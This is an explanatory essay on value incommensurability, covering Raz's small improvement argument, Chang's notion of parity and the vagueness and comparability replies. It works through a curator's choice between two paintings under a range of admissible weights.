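# Incommensurable Values as Grounds for Refusing Better-Scoring Replacements

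## What it means for a replacement to score better

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Whether any options are incommensurable matters for ordinary decisions to replace one valuable thing with another. Suppose a museum curator could replace a painting on the wall with a different one. She rates both out of ten for beauty and for historical importance. The current painting gets 7 and 4, and its rival gets 5 and 9. She averages the ratings, which gives the current painting 5.5 and the rival 7, and she replaces the current painting on the ground that the rival is better.

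Her arithmetic is correct, but the step from "this has the higher overall score" to "this is better" is doubtful. If the two paintings are incommensurable, the rival is not better despite its higher score, so the reason she gave for the change is false. The question of whether a higher overall score shows that a replacement is better belongs to a dispute that, according to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), took its present form in the 1980s with the work of the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz.

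E is the existing thing, and R is the option that would replace it. A score is a single number given to each option, and the option with the higher number counts as better overall.

### How two options can stand to each other

One thing can be better or worse than another only in some respect. Apples are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy, but "apples are worse" is incomplete. Ruth Chang gives this example in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* and calls the respect that matters the covering consideration. Her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject describes a piano competition judge who defends his choice of winner by saying that she played his favourite Chopin. The defence fails because the choice should have depended on musical talent. A score can likewise measure something irrelevant or leave out something relevant. This fault is common, and better measurement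 can fix it, but the difficulty about incommensurable options would remain even for a score that left nothing out.

The familiar ways to compare the value of two things are better, worse and equally good. For length, the corresponding relations cover every case, because either one stick is longer than the other or they have the same length. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

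Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, as he thought could be true of a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. This definition leaves open whether some other relation holds between them.

Chang calls two options incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation describes how things do stand to each other ("is better than"), not merely how they don't ("is not better than"). Most philosophers have assumed that better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations. If so, every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. Chang thinks this assumption is a substantive claim that people have mistaken for a definition. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable, since neither tastes better, and we would tell him that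 he had overlooked "equally good". Perhaps people who recognise only three relations have overlooked a fourth.

Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her best-known example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. The ice cream thought experiment does not establish that this relation exists, but it does show that we need a further premise to conclude that two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

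Chang and Raz use "incommensurable" differently, which can confuse anyone reading further. For Chang, it means that no common unit measures both items. This is closer to the word's Greek origin, in which the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit fits a whole number of times into both, though the diagonal is longer. Incommensurable things in her sense can often be ranked easily. There is presumably no unit that measures both justice and mercy, but a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for political legitimacy than a parking attendant's mercy in not writing a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* now follows Raz's usage, whereas its 2021 revision encouraged readers to keep the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one thing is than another. From here on, "incommensurable" has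 Raz's sense, which is the one that causes problems for scores, while "incomparable" and "on a par" are used as Chang defines them.

### Why a score ranks every pair

Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if every option has a number and a higher number counts as better, the scoring ranks one option in each pair above the other or ranks them as equally good. A ranking with this property is called a complete ordering. The completeness comes from the numbers, not from anything the curator learned about the paintings, since she would have got a winner or a tie whichever two she had rated.

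If E and R are incommensurable, giving each a single number misrepresents how they compare. Different numbers would rank one above the other, and equal numbers would rank them as equally good, but neither is true. Rabinowicz (2009) draws this consequence in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* and adds that giving each item a list of numbers may still work. The curator had such lists, (7, 4) and (5, 9), and if the paintings were incommensurable, she lost that information when she averaged each list.

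Anyone who uses a score to decide which option is better has therefore assumed that every pair of options can be ranked. The assumption may be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that it is a matter of logic. On their view, for any comparative, such as "taller" or "better", one of two things must be at least as tall, or as good, as the other. The existence of a score doesn't support that argument, because a score would produce a complete ordering whether or not the assumption was true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes much the same complaint about the single-number reward that developers train AI systems to maximize.

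### The same two options under different weights

The curator gave beauty and historical importance equal weight. Suppose she had not. Let *w* be the weight on the first value (beauty, in her case) and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. Then

- E scores 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 3*w*
- R scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

As *w* rises, E's score increases and R's decreases. The scores are equal when 4 + 3*w* = 9 − 4*w*, which gives *w* = 5/7, or about 0.71.

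| Weight on the first value | Score of E | Score of R | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.4 | R |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | R |
| 5/7 | 6.14 | 6.14 | neither |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.8 | E |

Suppose further that every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 is admissible, meaning that each is defensible and none is the correct one. The natural rule is then to call one option better only if it is ahead at every admissible weight, and to call the two equally good only if they tie at every admissible weight. R is not ahead at 0.8, E is not ahead at 0.4, and they tie at only one weight. So neither is better and they are not equally good, which is incommensurability in Raz's sense.

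Rabinowicz gives a more general version of this model in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, starting from the preferences a person may reasonably have. One thing is better than another if everybody ought to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Permissible preferences can differ in this way when, for example, more than one set of weights is admissible.

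The example also shows when incommensurability cannot justify keeping an existing thing. Had the admissible weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6, R would have been ahead at all of them and therefore better. Someone who claims that E and R are incommensurable must therefore defend the admissibility of at least one weight above 5/7, which a critic can dispute. If R had rated 8 and 5, it would have beaten E on both values and so at every weight, and incommensurability would have given no grounds for refusing it.

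Scores are still useful on this model. The equal weighting is one of the admissible weightings, so R can be better than E only if it is ahead at 0.5. If the curator had found R level or behind, she could have concluded that it was not better. But she found R ahead, and that alone does not show that R is better.

R leads from a weight of 0.4 up to 5/7, which is nearly four-fifths of the range from 0.4 to 0.8. Whether this lead supports replacing E depends on why there is a range at all. If one weight is correct and the curator doesn't know which, she can assign probabilities to the weights. If she treats every weight in the range as equally likely, the expected scores are those at the midpoint, 0.6, where R has 6.6 and E has 5.8, so replacing E looks sensible. If no weight is correct, there is nothing to assign probabilities to, and the share of the range on which R leads has no obvious bearing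 on which painting is better. The case against the score therefore depends on the claim that no weight is correct, and ignorance of the correct weight would not be enough.

People who agree about the numbers may still disagree about whether R is better. John Broome, who has long argued that apparent incommensurability is vagueness, can treat each admissible weight as one way of making the vague word "better" precise. It is then neither true nor false that R is better, whereas on Rabinowicz's reading it is false.

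Not all defenders of incommensurability accept the model either. Chang treats being on a par as a basic relation, so she does not need to construct it from many weightings that each rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to the other. The model also starts by scoring beauty at 7 and historical importance at 9 on comparable scales, which will seem too large a concession to anyone who doubts that such values have units. It is best taken as one clear way in which options could be incommensurable, and other accounts remain available if it fails.

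### Need not replace, may keep, must keep

Grant that E and R are incommensurable. Three conclusions about what the curator should do are easy to run together:

1. She is not required to replace E.
2. She is permitted to keep E.
3. She is required to keep E.

Each is stronger than the one before, and it is easy to mistake a case that supports only the weakest for one that supports the strongest, so the cases that follow need checking against all three.

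The supposed requirement to replace E depended on R being better. Since R is not better, its higher score does not require her to replace E, though something else might, such as a promise to a lender.

Being permitted to keep E is not quite the same as not being required to replace it, because permission depends on what it takes to justify a choice, and theories differ on that. Under maximization, the economist Amartya Sen's answer, an option need only not be worse than any alternative, so both E and R qualify. Under optimization, the older answer, an option must be at least as good as every alternative. Neither E nor R meets that standard, so the curator is not required to replace the painting but has no justification for keeping it.

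Chang takes a position between the two, which she calls comparativism. On this view, a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, which can be that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are on a par. The curator can therefore be justified in keeping E if E and R are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. In that case she can only "plump" for one of them, an arbitrary selection that Chang places outside the scope of practical reason. Chang distinguishes plumping from "picking" between equally good options, which is also arbitrary but which reason supports.

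Her argument against maximization is that incomparable options don't compete with each other, so an option isn't acceptable just because no alternative is better. She suspects that the contrary intuition comes from narrower domains such as law. The law doesn't regulate how often people brush their teeth, so any frequency is legally acceptable by default. Practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so no intentional act is acceptable by default in this way.

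Raz, by contrast, held that where there are reasons for each of two incommensurable options, choosing either one is choosing on the basis of reason. This seems the more natural description of the choice between the paintings. A curator who keeps E can point to its beauty as a reason to keep it. But she cannot point to a reason for E *over* R, and Chang thinks a choice cannot be justified if the options cannot be compared. So the permission to keep E is secure if the paintings are on a par and disputed if they are incomparable, which is one practical reason to distinguish the two cases.

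None of these theories implies a requirement to keep E. Incommensurability is symmetrical, so if E is incommensurable with R, then R is incommensurable with E. Whatever support the relation alone gives the curator for keeping the old painting, it also gives her for hanging the new one. To get from "neither is better" to "keep what is there", she needs a further premise that favours E more than R, and that premise must help make keeping E obligatory, not just permissible. *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* discusses the view that a reason has both a justifying weight and a requiring weight. On this view, a consideration such as the old painting's beauty could do a great deal to make an act permissible but little to make it obligatory.

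The needed premise could be that the change would take money or effort, or that the museum may have committed itself to the painting. G. A. Cohen defended a bolder premise, that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when its replacement would be better. If he is right, there is reason to keep the old painting whether or not it is incommensurable with its replacement.

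## Lawyer or clarinettist: Raz's test for incommensurable options

E and R were incommensurable in the museum example because the example stipulated a range of admissible weights. Real choices don't come with a stated range, so we need another test to show that two real options are incommensurable. Joseph Raz gave one in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. To test whether they are equally good, he considers a slightly improved legal career, such as the same job with slightly higher pay. If the two original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

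Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, illustrates the idea with cars. A buyer who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda seems indifferent between them. Yet he would easily choose an identical Honda selling for a few dollars less over the first Honda. If he were truly indifferent between the Toyota and the first Honda, he would also prefer the cheaper Honda to the Toyota, but most buyers would still be undecided.

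This is the small improvement test. Raz treats passing it as sufficient but not necessary for incommensurability. Failing it proves little, because the improvement tried may have been too big.

### The argument behind the test

Ruth Chang later called this reasoning the small improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows her formulation. Let A be the legal career, A+ the slightly improved legal career and B the musical career. We compare all three in the same respect, such as how good a career each would be for this person.

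1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The conclusion relies on the principle that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B by premise 2, which contradicts premise 3. In 1958, before Raz's book, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument that concerns preferences and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

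Premise 2 is hard to deny when the improvement is just more of something good. One way to resist it is Nien-hê Hsieh's suggestion that some values are "clumpy", meaning that they sort things into groups, as hotel stars do. Two three-star hotels still have the same number of stars after one of them gets new curtains. If careers were good only in this coarse way, higher pay would not make the legal career better, and the two careers could be equally good. But higher pay does seem to make a career better for the person who has it, if only slightly.

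Premise 3 rests on judgements about cases. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes someone who can save either his mother from a flood or his father from an avalanche. He then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. Saving his father is now better than he thought, because he would get counselling for his mother's death, but this does not make him prefer it to saving his mother. In a trivial example from the same paper, someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than he thought. It would be strange to tell him that he must now go bowling. The judgement is similar whether a life or an afternoon is at stake, so incommensurability is not the same as a choice being close or unimportant.

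Most of the controversy is about premise 1. A defender of scores could say that the musical career was slightly better than the legal one all along, by more than the extra pay is worth. That would explain why A+ is not better than B. The natural response is to also improve the musical career slightly, to B+, and compare it with A. If B were better than A, B+ would be too, so if B+ is not better than A, neither is B. By the same reasoning, if A+ is not better than B, neither is A. Running the test both ways therefore supports premise 1 as well as premise 3.

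The defender of scores must then say that one of the two small improvements settles the choice, even though neither seems to. Whether this is plausible depends on why it seems otherwise, and Raz's explanation has three main rivals. We will first consider what follows if Raz is right, then turn to the rivals.

### Choosing among options that reason leaves open

In "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997), Raz contrasts two pictures of human action. In the rationalist picture, an agent typically takes an action because she thinks the strongest reason supports it. In the classical picture, she typically chooses from among the options she considers rationally eligible. Elson explains in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that an option is rationally eligible if no other option is better, so choosing it would not go against the agent's reasons. Suppose five restaurants in a town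 are incommensurable with one another and better than all the rest. A diner's reasons rule out the others but don't favour any one of the five, so she simply chooses one.

A rationalist could accept a few such cases as oddities, so Raz's case for the classical picture depends on incommensurability being common. Elson reconstructs his argument for that as follows. If anything could break nearly all these deadlocks, it would be the agent's desires, because someone who has to choose usually wants one option more. But Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to choose it. So reasons will often leave several options open.

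Elson questions the claim about desires. He says he often plumps for an option without coming to want it more, and could just as well have gone the other way. Desires can also be imprecise. Someone who wants both a short commute and a large room to write in may have no definite view about how many extra minutes on the train a square metre is worth. This objection partly helps Raz, since it suggests that many choices would stay open even if desires were reasons. But Elson thinks vagueness keeps them open, which is one of the rival explanations.

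According to *Beyond Rationalism*, Raz accepts that an agent's view of her reasons is typically not enough to explain why she does what she does. A clarinettist who turns down a legal career can explain what is good about playing music, but she can't explain by reasons alone why she chose music over law, because she could have explained the opposite choice equally well. Some people will find this unsatisfying, but it fits the way people often talk about their careers.

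Suppose that she already plays in an orchestra when a law firm offers her a job. If the careers are incommensurable, she may turn the offer down. If the firm then raises the salary a little, she may still turn it down, because being better than the first offer doesn't make the new one better than the orchestra. She may also accept either offer, since Raz's argument permits her to stay but doesn't require it.

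### How large a gain ends the permission

In the museum example, we can calculate when a permission of this kind ends. E is rated 7 for beauty and 4 for historical importance, R is rated 5 and 9, and every weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.8 is admissible. Suppose a conservator cleans R and its beauty rises to 5.5. Its equal-weight score rises from 7 to 7.25, so someone who goes by the score will think the case for replacing E is stronger. But at a weight of 0.8, E still scores higher, at 6.4 to 6.2. As in Raz's example, the cleaned R is better than the uncleaned R at every weight, but it is still not better than E.

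If cleaning had raised R's beauty to 6.5, R would have won by 7 to 6.4 at a weight of 0.8. That is the admissible weight at which E does best against R, so R would have won at all the others too. R would then be better than E, and the curator could no longer appeal to incommensurability to justify keeping E. The permission to keep E ends once R's beauty passes 5.75, the rating at which the two paintings tie at 0.8.

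| R's ratings (beauty, importance) | Equal-weight score of R | Score of R at 0.8 (E has 6.4) | Is R better than E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 9 | 7.0 | 5.8 | no |
| 5.5, 9 | 7.25 | 6.2 | no |
| 5, 10 | 7.5 | 6.0 | no |
| 5.8, 9 | 7.4 | 6.44 | yes |
| 6.5, 9 | 7.75 | 7.0 | yes |

The third and fourth rows show that the size of the gain in the score doesn't determine whether R is better than E. Raising R's importance to a perfect 10 gives it an equal-weight score of 7.5, but R is still not better than E. Raising its beauty to 5.8 gives it a score of only 7.4, but R is then better. The gain has to make up for what R lacks compared with E, which is beauty. Someone who wants to show that a replacement is better should therefore ask what the existing thing does well, and improve the replacement in that respect.

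The test also works if the conservator cleans E instead. With its beauty raised to 7.5, E still loses to R at a weight of 0.4, by 5.4 to 7.4. So a small improvement to either painting doesn't oblige the curator to choose it.

Nobody has exact weights for careers, but we would naturally expect a similar limit. Chang thinks two careers can be on a par, and that a large enough rise in salary can still make one of them better. A clarinettist who turns down a slightly larger salary may be relying on incommensurability. If she would refuse any salary, however large, she probably has some other reason or is making a mistake.

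Could there be pairs of options for which no gain is large enough to make one better than the other? Andreou, in *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, discusses a "huge-improvement argument" for incomparability, which starts from improvements much larger than Raz's. She thinks there is a way around the argument, but concludes that if any options are incomparable, at least one of them can't be classified as positive, negative or fairly neutral overall. The two careers and the two paintings are clearly good, so they don't fit this description. Something with a very good side and a very bad side might, and the permission to refuse might then have no obvious limit.

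### Perhaps we don't know which is better

Someone looking at two distant towers may be unable to tell which is taller. Adding a brick to the first wouldn't help him decide, and he might well say that it still doesn't look taller than the second. Yet either one of the original towers was taller or they were the same height. On one view, the careers are like the towers. Donald Regan held that, for any two things specified well enough, either one has more intrinsic value or the two are precisely equal. If he is right, anyone who makes the small improvement argument mistakes "we can't tell that A+ is better" for "A+ is not better".

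This would change what the curator should do. If she treats every weight in the range as equally likely to be correct, R already has the higher expected score, and cleaning R to 5.5 for beauty raises that score from 6.6 to 6.9. Small gains now always count, and if the expected scores had been equal, even the smallest gain would have decided the choice. So on the ignorance view she loses the permission that Raz's argument seemed to give her, unless she has reason to think the correct weight is probably near 0.8, in which case she should keep E because it is probably better.

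She may also have reason to find out more before she decides. Elson points out that further deliberation, like any other activity, has drawbacks as well as benefits. He inspects avocados carefully at the supermarket and bananas hardly at all, because avocados are more often bad. A curator who might be about to sell E, and could not buy it back, has more reason than usual to look again. But this is only a reason to wait, and it lapses once further inquiry is not worth the trouble.

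The ignorance view is certainly right about many hard choices. Somebody who has never worked as a lawyer doesn't know how tedious she would find it, and that may be the only reason she can't rank the careers. The small improvement test is only informative if the judgement would survive more information. For the towers, a tape measure would supply the missing information. But a curator could know every fact about the pigments, the painter and the provenance, and still find that neither painting was better. Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that such imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

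Regan could reply that the correct weight is itself one of the facts, and that nobody has discovered it. This is consistent, but it is hard to see what would make one weight correct or how anyone could find it. To tell the two explanations apart in a particular case, we can ask the curator what she could learn that would settle the question. If she can name something, the explanation is probably ignorance, and she should treat the choice as a decision under uncertainty.

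### "Better" may be vague

John Broome thinks the small improvement argument has a different flaw. "Better" may be vague in the same way as "bald". For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Elson uses "tall" to explain why this matters. A woman who is not determinately tall may be a borderline case, but a woman who is determinately not tall can't be. Raz needs the claim that the improved legal career is determinately not better than the musical one, but several critics of the argument say that our intuitions support only the weaker claim that it is not determinately better.

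Broome also argues that vagueness excludes incommensurability altogether. He takes the musical career as a standard and imagines a line of legal careers, each slightly better than the last. The musical career is better than those at the bottom of the line, and those at the top are better than it. In between, there may be a zone of legal careers for which it is not true that they are better than the standard or that they are worse. Broome calls this "soft indeterminacy" if both claims are neither true nor false, and "hard indeterminacy", which Raz's example requires, if both are false.

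The argument against a hard zone relies on what Broome calls the collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative, such as "heavier" or "better". For example, if it is false that *y* is heavier than *x*, and not false that *x* is heavier than *y*, then it is true that *x* is heavier than *y*.

1. Suppose the zone is hard.
2. Since "better" is vague, the zone has no sharp upper edge. So there is some legal career near the edge, L, of which it is neither true nor false that it is better than the musical career.
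3. L is better than careers in the hard zone, and the musical career is not better than those. So it is false that the musical career is better than L.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is true that L is better than the musical career.
5. This contradicts step 2, so the zone is not hard.

A soft zone avoids the problem, because neither claim is false within it and the principle never applies there.

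Almost everything depends on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to it. A problem case is easy to construct. Suppose Ann and Ben have given equal amounts to charity, except that Ann has also given money to a club that is a borderline case of a charity. It is false that Ben has given more to charity than Ann, but it is not false that Ann has given more than Ben. The collapsing principle then implies that it is true that Ann has given more. But surely this is indeterminate, because it is indeterminate whether the club is a charity.

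Rabinowicz also replied to Broome by showing how to add vagueness to a formal model that has room for incommensurability. The paintings can illustrate how the two might coexist. Suppose that every weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.75 is clearly admissible, that weights above 0.85 clearly are not, and that those in between are borderline. Then:

- R with a beauty rating of 5 draws level with E at a weight of about 0.71. E is ahead at 0.75, which is clearly admissible, so R is clearly not better.
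- R with a beauty rating of 5.5 draws level at about 0.77. Whether it is better depends on the borderline weights, so it is neither true nor false that it is better.
- R with a beauty rating of 6.5 draws level at about 0.91, so it is clearly better.

The indeterminacy here is hard but has a vague boundary, a combination Broome says is impossible. Raz accepted both hard indeterminacy and vagueness, and attributed the vague cases to the general indeterminacy of language.

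Defenders of the vagueness view have another argument, which does not rely on the collapsing principle. Everyone agrees that evaluative words are vague. If vagueness can explain all the cases of apparent incommensurability, we don't need to believe in incommensurability as well. This is reasonable, but the argument is only as strong as the claim that vagueness explains all the cases.

The dispute between Raz and Broome matters less for the curator than one might expect. Elson argues that if it is indeterminate which of two options is best, and determinate that every other option is worse, then choosing either is acceptable. A critic cannot truly say that the agent ought to have chosen the other. He compares this to walking along a row of men arranged by height and having to say whether each is tall. The person has to switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere among the borderline cases, and nobody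 could fairly criticise him for exactly where he switches. Elson also mentions Susanna Rinard's stricter view that in such cases it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. On that view the curator has a weaker defence, although it is still not true that she acted wrongly.

Improving R has nearly the same effect too. A small gain leaves R better under some ways of making "better" precise and worse under others. If the gain is large enough, R is better under all of them, so it is true that R is better. Broome also denies that vague zones have to be narrow or unimportant, so replacing incommensurability with vagueness need not shrink the permission.

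### Perhaps all things are comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, reject the conclusion of the small improvement argument on linguistic and logical grounds. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which says that if a comparative applies to two things, one of them must rank at least as high as the other. They take a comparative to apply to a thing if the thing ranks at least as high as itself. Since "at least as good" means "better or equally good", it follows that the lawyer's career is better than the clarinettist's, worse, or equally good.

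Dorr and colleagues argue that certain inferences that seem obviously valid need Comparability to explain them, and that denying it has absurd consequences. Some rules about comparatives do seem to hold whatever the comparative means. In an example they cite, if John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary is "glofer" than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. But that example supports transitivity, and Comparability is less obvious. People who say that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good do not sound as though they are contradicting themselves.

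Another of their premises, Strong Monotonicity, poses more of a problem for Raz. On this premise, anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose that neither the legal career nor its improved version is better or worse than the musical career. If the improved legal career is good, the musical career must be good too, since otherwise the improved legal career would be better than it. And if the musical career is good, the original legal career must be good, for the same reason. So the improved legal career can't be good unless the original one is, wherever we set the standard for being good. This is odd, because the improved career is better, so we might expect some standard to fall between the two.

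Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity. The paintings suggest one way the principle could fail. Suppose a painting is good if it scores at least 6 at every admissible weight. A painting with 6.5 for both beauty and importance is then good, and R is not, because it scores only 5.8 at 0.8. But R scores 7 at equal weights, so the other painting is not better than R. Dorr and colleagues could answer that R is a borderline case of a good painting, and that Strong Monotonicity applies only to paintings that are definitely not good. The dispute is then partly about what "good" means, and examples alone seem unlikely to settle it.

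In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues derive further controversial conclusions about preference and choice from Comparability. They acknowledge that people who find these conclusions unacceptable may take them as more reasons to reject the principle. That is fair, because when a general principle implies a surprising conclusion about lawyers and clarinettists, we can either accept the conclusion or reject the principle, depending on whether the principle or our judgement about the careers is more certain.

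Even if Comparability is true, it doesn't follow that the curator must hang R. The principle implies that one painting is at least as good as the other, without implying which. It also doesn't explain why nobody can tell. If the explanation is ignorance, she should go by the probabilities, which may favour replacing E. If it is vagueness, Elson's defence of choosing either painting still applies, because his view already includes a complete ranking. On each way of making "better" precise, one painting is better or the two are equally good, and it is only indeterminate which ranking is right.

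## Mozart and Michelangelo: Chang's argument that options can be on a par

If the small improvement argument works, neither of the curator's paintings is better and they are not equally good, but they might still be comparable. On Chang's view, the curator can justify keeping E if the paintings are on a par, but can only choose it arbitrarily if they are incomparable. Chang argues for parity using the example of Mozart, Michelangelo and a very bad sculptor.

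### The respect in which we compare things

According to Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, every comparison needs a covering consideration, but this can be just a list of whatever matters, such as the salary, the interest of the work and the time left for family, under a name like "goodness as a career". It does not have to be a value that underlies all the others. So Chang can call two careers comparable without claiming that a common unit measures salary and family time.

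The choice of covering consideration affects which relations are possible. In an example from Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, you can save either your own child or two strangers. Saving the strangers is exactly twice as good with respect to the number of lives saved. With respect to the goodness of saving lives, however, there may be no unit for such an exact comparison, and the options could be on a par.

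A museum that ranks paintings by how many visitors they attract will similarly find a winner or a tie in every pair, but its ranking measures popularity. Chang describes someone who can't tell whether he would enjoy a Hitchcock thriller or a Bach concert more, so he makes the decision easier by changing the covering consideration to novelty. This may be sensible, but it doesn't tell him which he would enjoy more.

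### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang's chaining argument aims to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable with respect to creativity, the covering consideration, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

1. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative.
2. We can imagine a chain of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo in which each differs from the next by a small change in one respect of creativity and is otherwise the same.
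3. If two things that are very different in value are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step up from Talentlessi, with the sculptor after that, and eventually with Michelangelo.
5. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation holds between them.

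The argument requires only that each step from one sculptor to the next preserves comparability with Mozart. A sculptor doesn't have to be more creative overall than the one before, since too much of one good quality can spoil the whole. The argument also doesn't assume that if Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi with Michelangelo, then Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. That assumption would give the conclusion immediately, but it would also make almost everything comparable, since most good things are comparable with something terrible.

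The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Chang finds it hard to believe that a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law could become incomparable because one of them changed slightly in one respect. On her account, there is some difference in value between any two comparable things, even if it is zero, whereas between incomparable things there is no difference at all, not even a difference of zero. A tiny change in salary seems too small to eliminate the difference between the two careers.

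We can build a similar chain for the paintings. E keeps its ratings of 7 for beauty and 4 for importance, R's beauty stays at 5, and R's importance rises from 1 to 9 in steps of a tenth. As before, every weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.8 is admissible. When R's importance is 5.3, E is ahead at every admissible weight, though only by 5.20 to 5.18 at a weight of 0.4. Raising R's importance by another tenth, to 5.4, puts R ahead by 5.24 to 5.20 at that weight, so neither painting is better.

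Anyone who accepts such a chain must agree that this happens somewhere along it, even if it is vague where. Chang thinks the paintings then pass from one comparative relation to another, while a believer in incomparability thinks they pass from a comparative relation to none. It is not obvious that a tenth of a point could cause the first change but not the second, even though losing every relation sounds like a bigger change than swapping one for another.

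Chang accepts that premise 3 has exceptions. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, as many economists have thought, and so call one outcome better only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome in which Ann has 10 and Ben has 9 is then incomparable with one in which Ann has 9 and Ben has 10. If Ann had one more in the second outcome, it would be better than the first, so here a small change in one respect does make incomparable outcomes comparable.

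Chang therefore restricts the premise to cases in which we can trade off one respect against another. So someone who doubts that we can trade off beauty against historical importance can accept everything she says about Mozart and still deny that the paintings are on a par.

A chain can also fail because a change of degree introduces a new factor. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point she becomes rich, and this may affect her career's value in a way the earlier raises did not. Chang answers that not every chain has this problem, and that one good chain is enough to show parity is possible.

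*Parity and Comparability* raises the different worry that premise 3 leaves very little room for incomparability anywhere. This might not trouble Chang, who wrote in 1997 that she thought no bearers of value are incomparable. But it should worry anyone who wants to use the argument and still believes that many things are incomparable.

### The paradox of the heap

The chaining argument has the same form as an ancient paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The reasoning fails because "heap" is vague, and perhaps premise 3 is plausible only because "comparable" is vague.

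Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so we can keep adding one without ever leaving the natural numbers. She also observes that "comparable", unlike "bald", doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she is not sure this is decisive.

She relies more on a thought experiment about how we may settle borderline cases. Jack has to sort things into two piles according to whether a word applies to them. He knows every relevant fact, and nothing else depends on the result. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, so Jack may flip a coin. He and Jill have no real disagreement if she puts Herbert in the other pile, but they do if Jack sorts Mozart as more creative than Michelangelo and Jill doesn't. A coin also couldn't settle whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making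 many people happy. Chang infers that the hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

Chang calls the question that stays open after an arbitrary ruling "resolutional remainder". Some defenders of vagueness suggest that the question only seems open because the stakes are high, or because we know that others might have ruled differently. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she responds with the example of a teacher comparing two children's finger paintings. Little depends on the comparison and the teacher may feel no unease, yet if she arbitrarily declares one painting more beautiful, she hasn't settled whether it is. This is a fair answer to the point about stakes. But declaring Herbert bald doesn't make him bald in the ordinary sense either. Perhaps we mind changing what we mean by "better" but not what we mean by "bald".

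Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's thought experiment targets the wrong kind of vagueness. It is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. But they could be definitely incomparable while sculptors lower down the chain are borderline between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him. Similarly, someone with a million pounds is definitely rich, yet we can "prove" that he isn't by starting with someone who has one pound and claiming that an extra pound never makes anyone rich.

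If incomparability has a vague border of this kind, premise 3 would seem compelling even if it were false. If the border is sharp, accepting premise 3 just means denying that the border exists, which gives people who believe in it no reason to change their minds.

Elson doesn't claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that Chang definitely commits the fallacy of the heap. We know that the argument about pounds fails because we already know that millionaires are rich, but we have no such independent knowledge that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, his objection seems to show that the chaining argument doesn't prove that options can be on a par. The case for parity has to depend partly on how well it describes hard choices.

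### A difference that favours neither option

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) describes parity by asking whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether it is greater than zero.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
| On a par | no | yes |
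| Incomparable | there is no difference, not even zero | not applicable |

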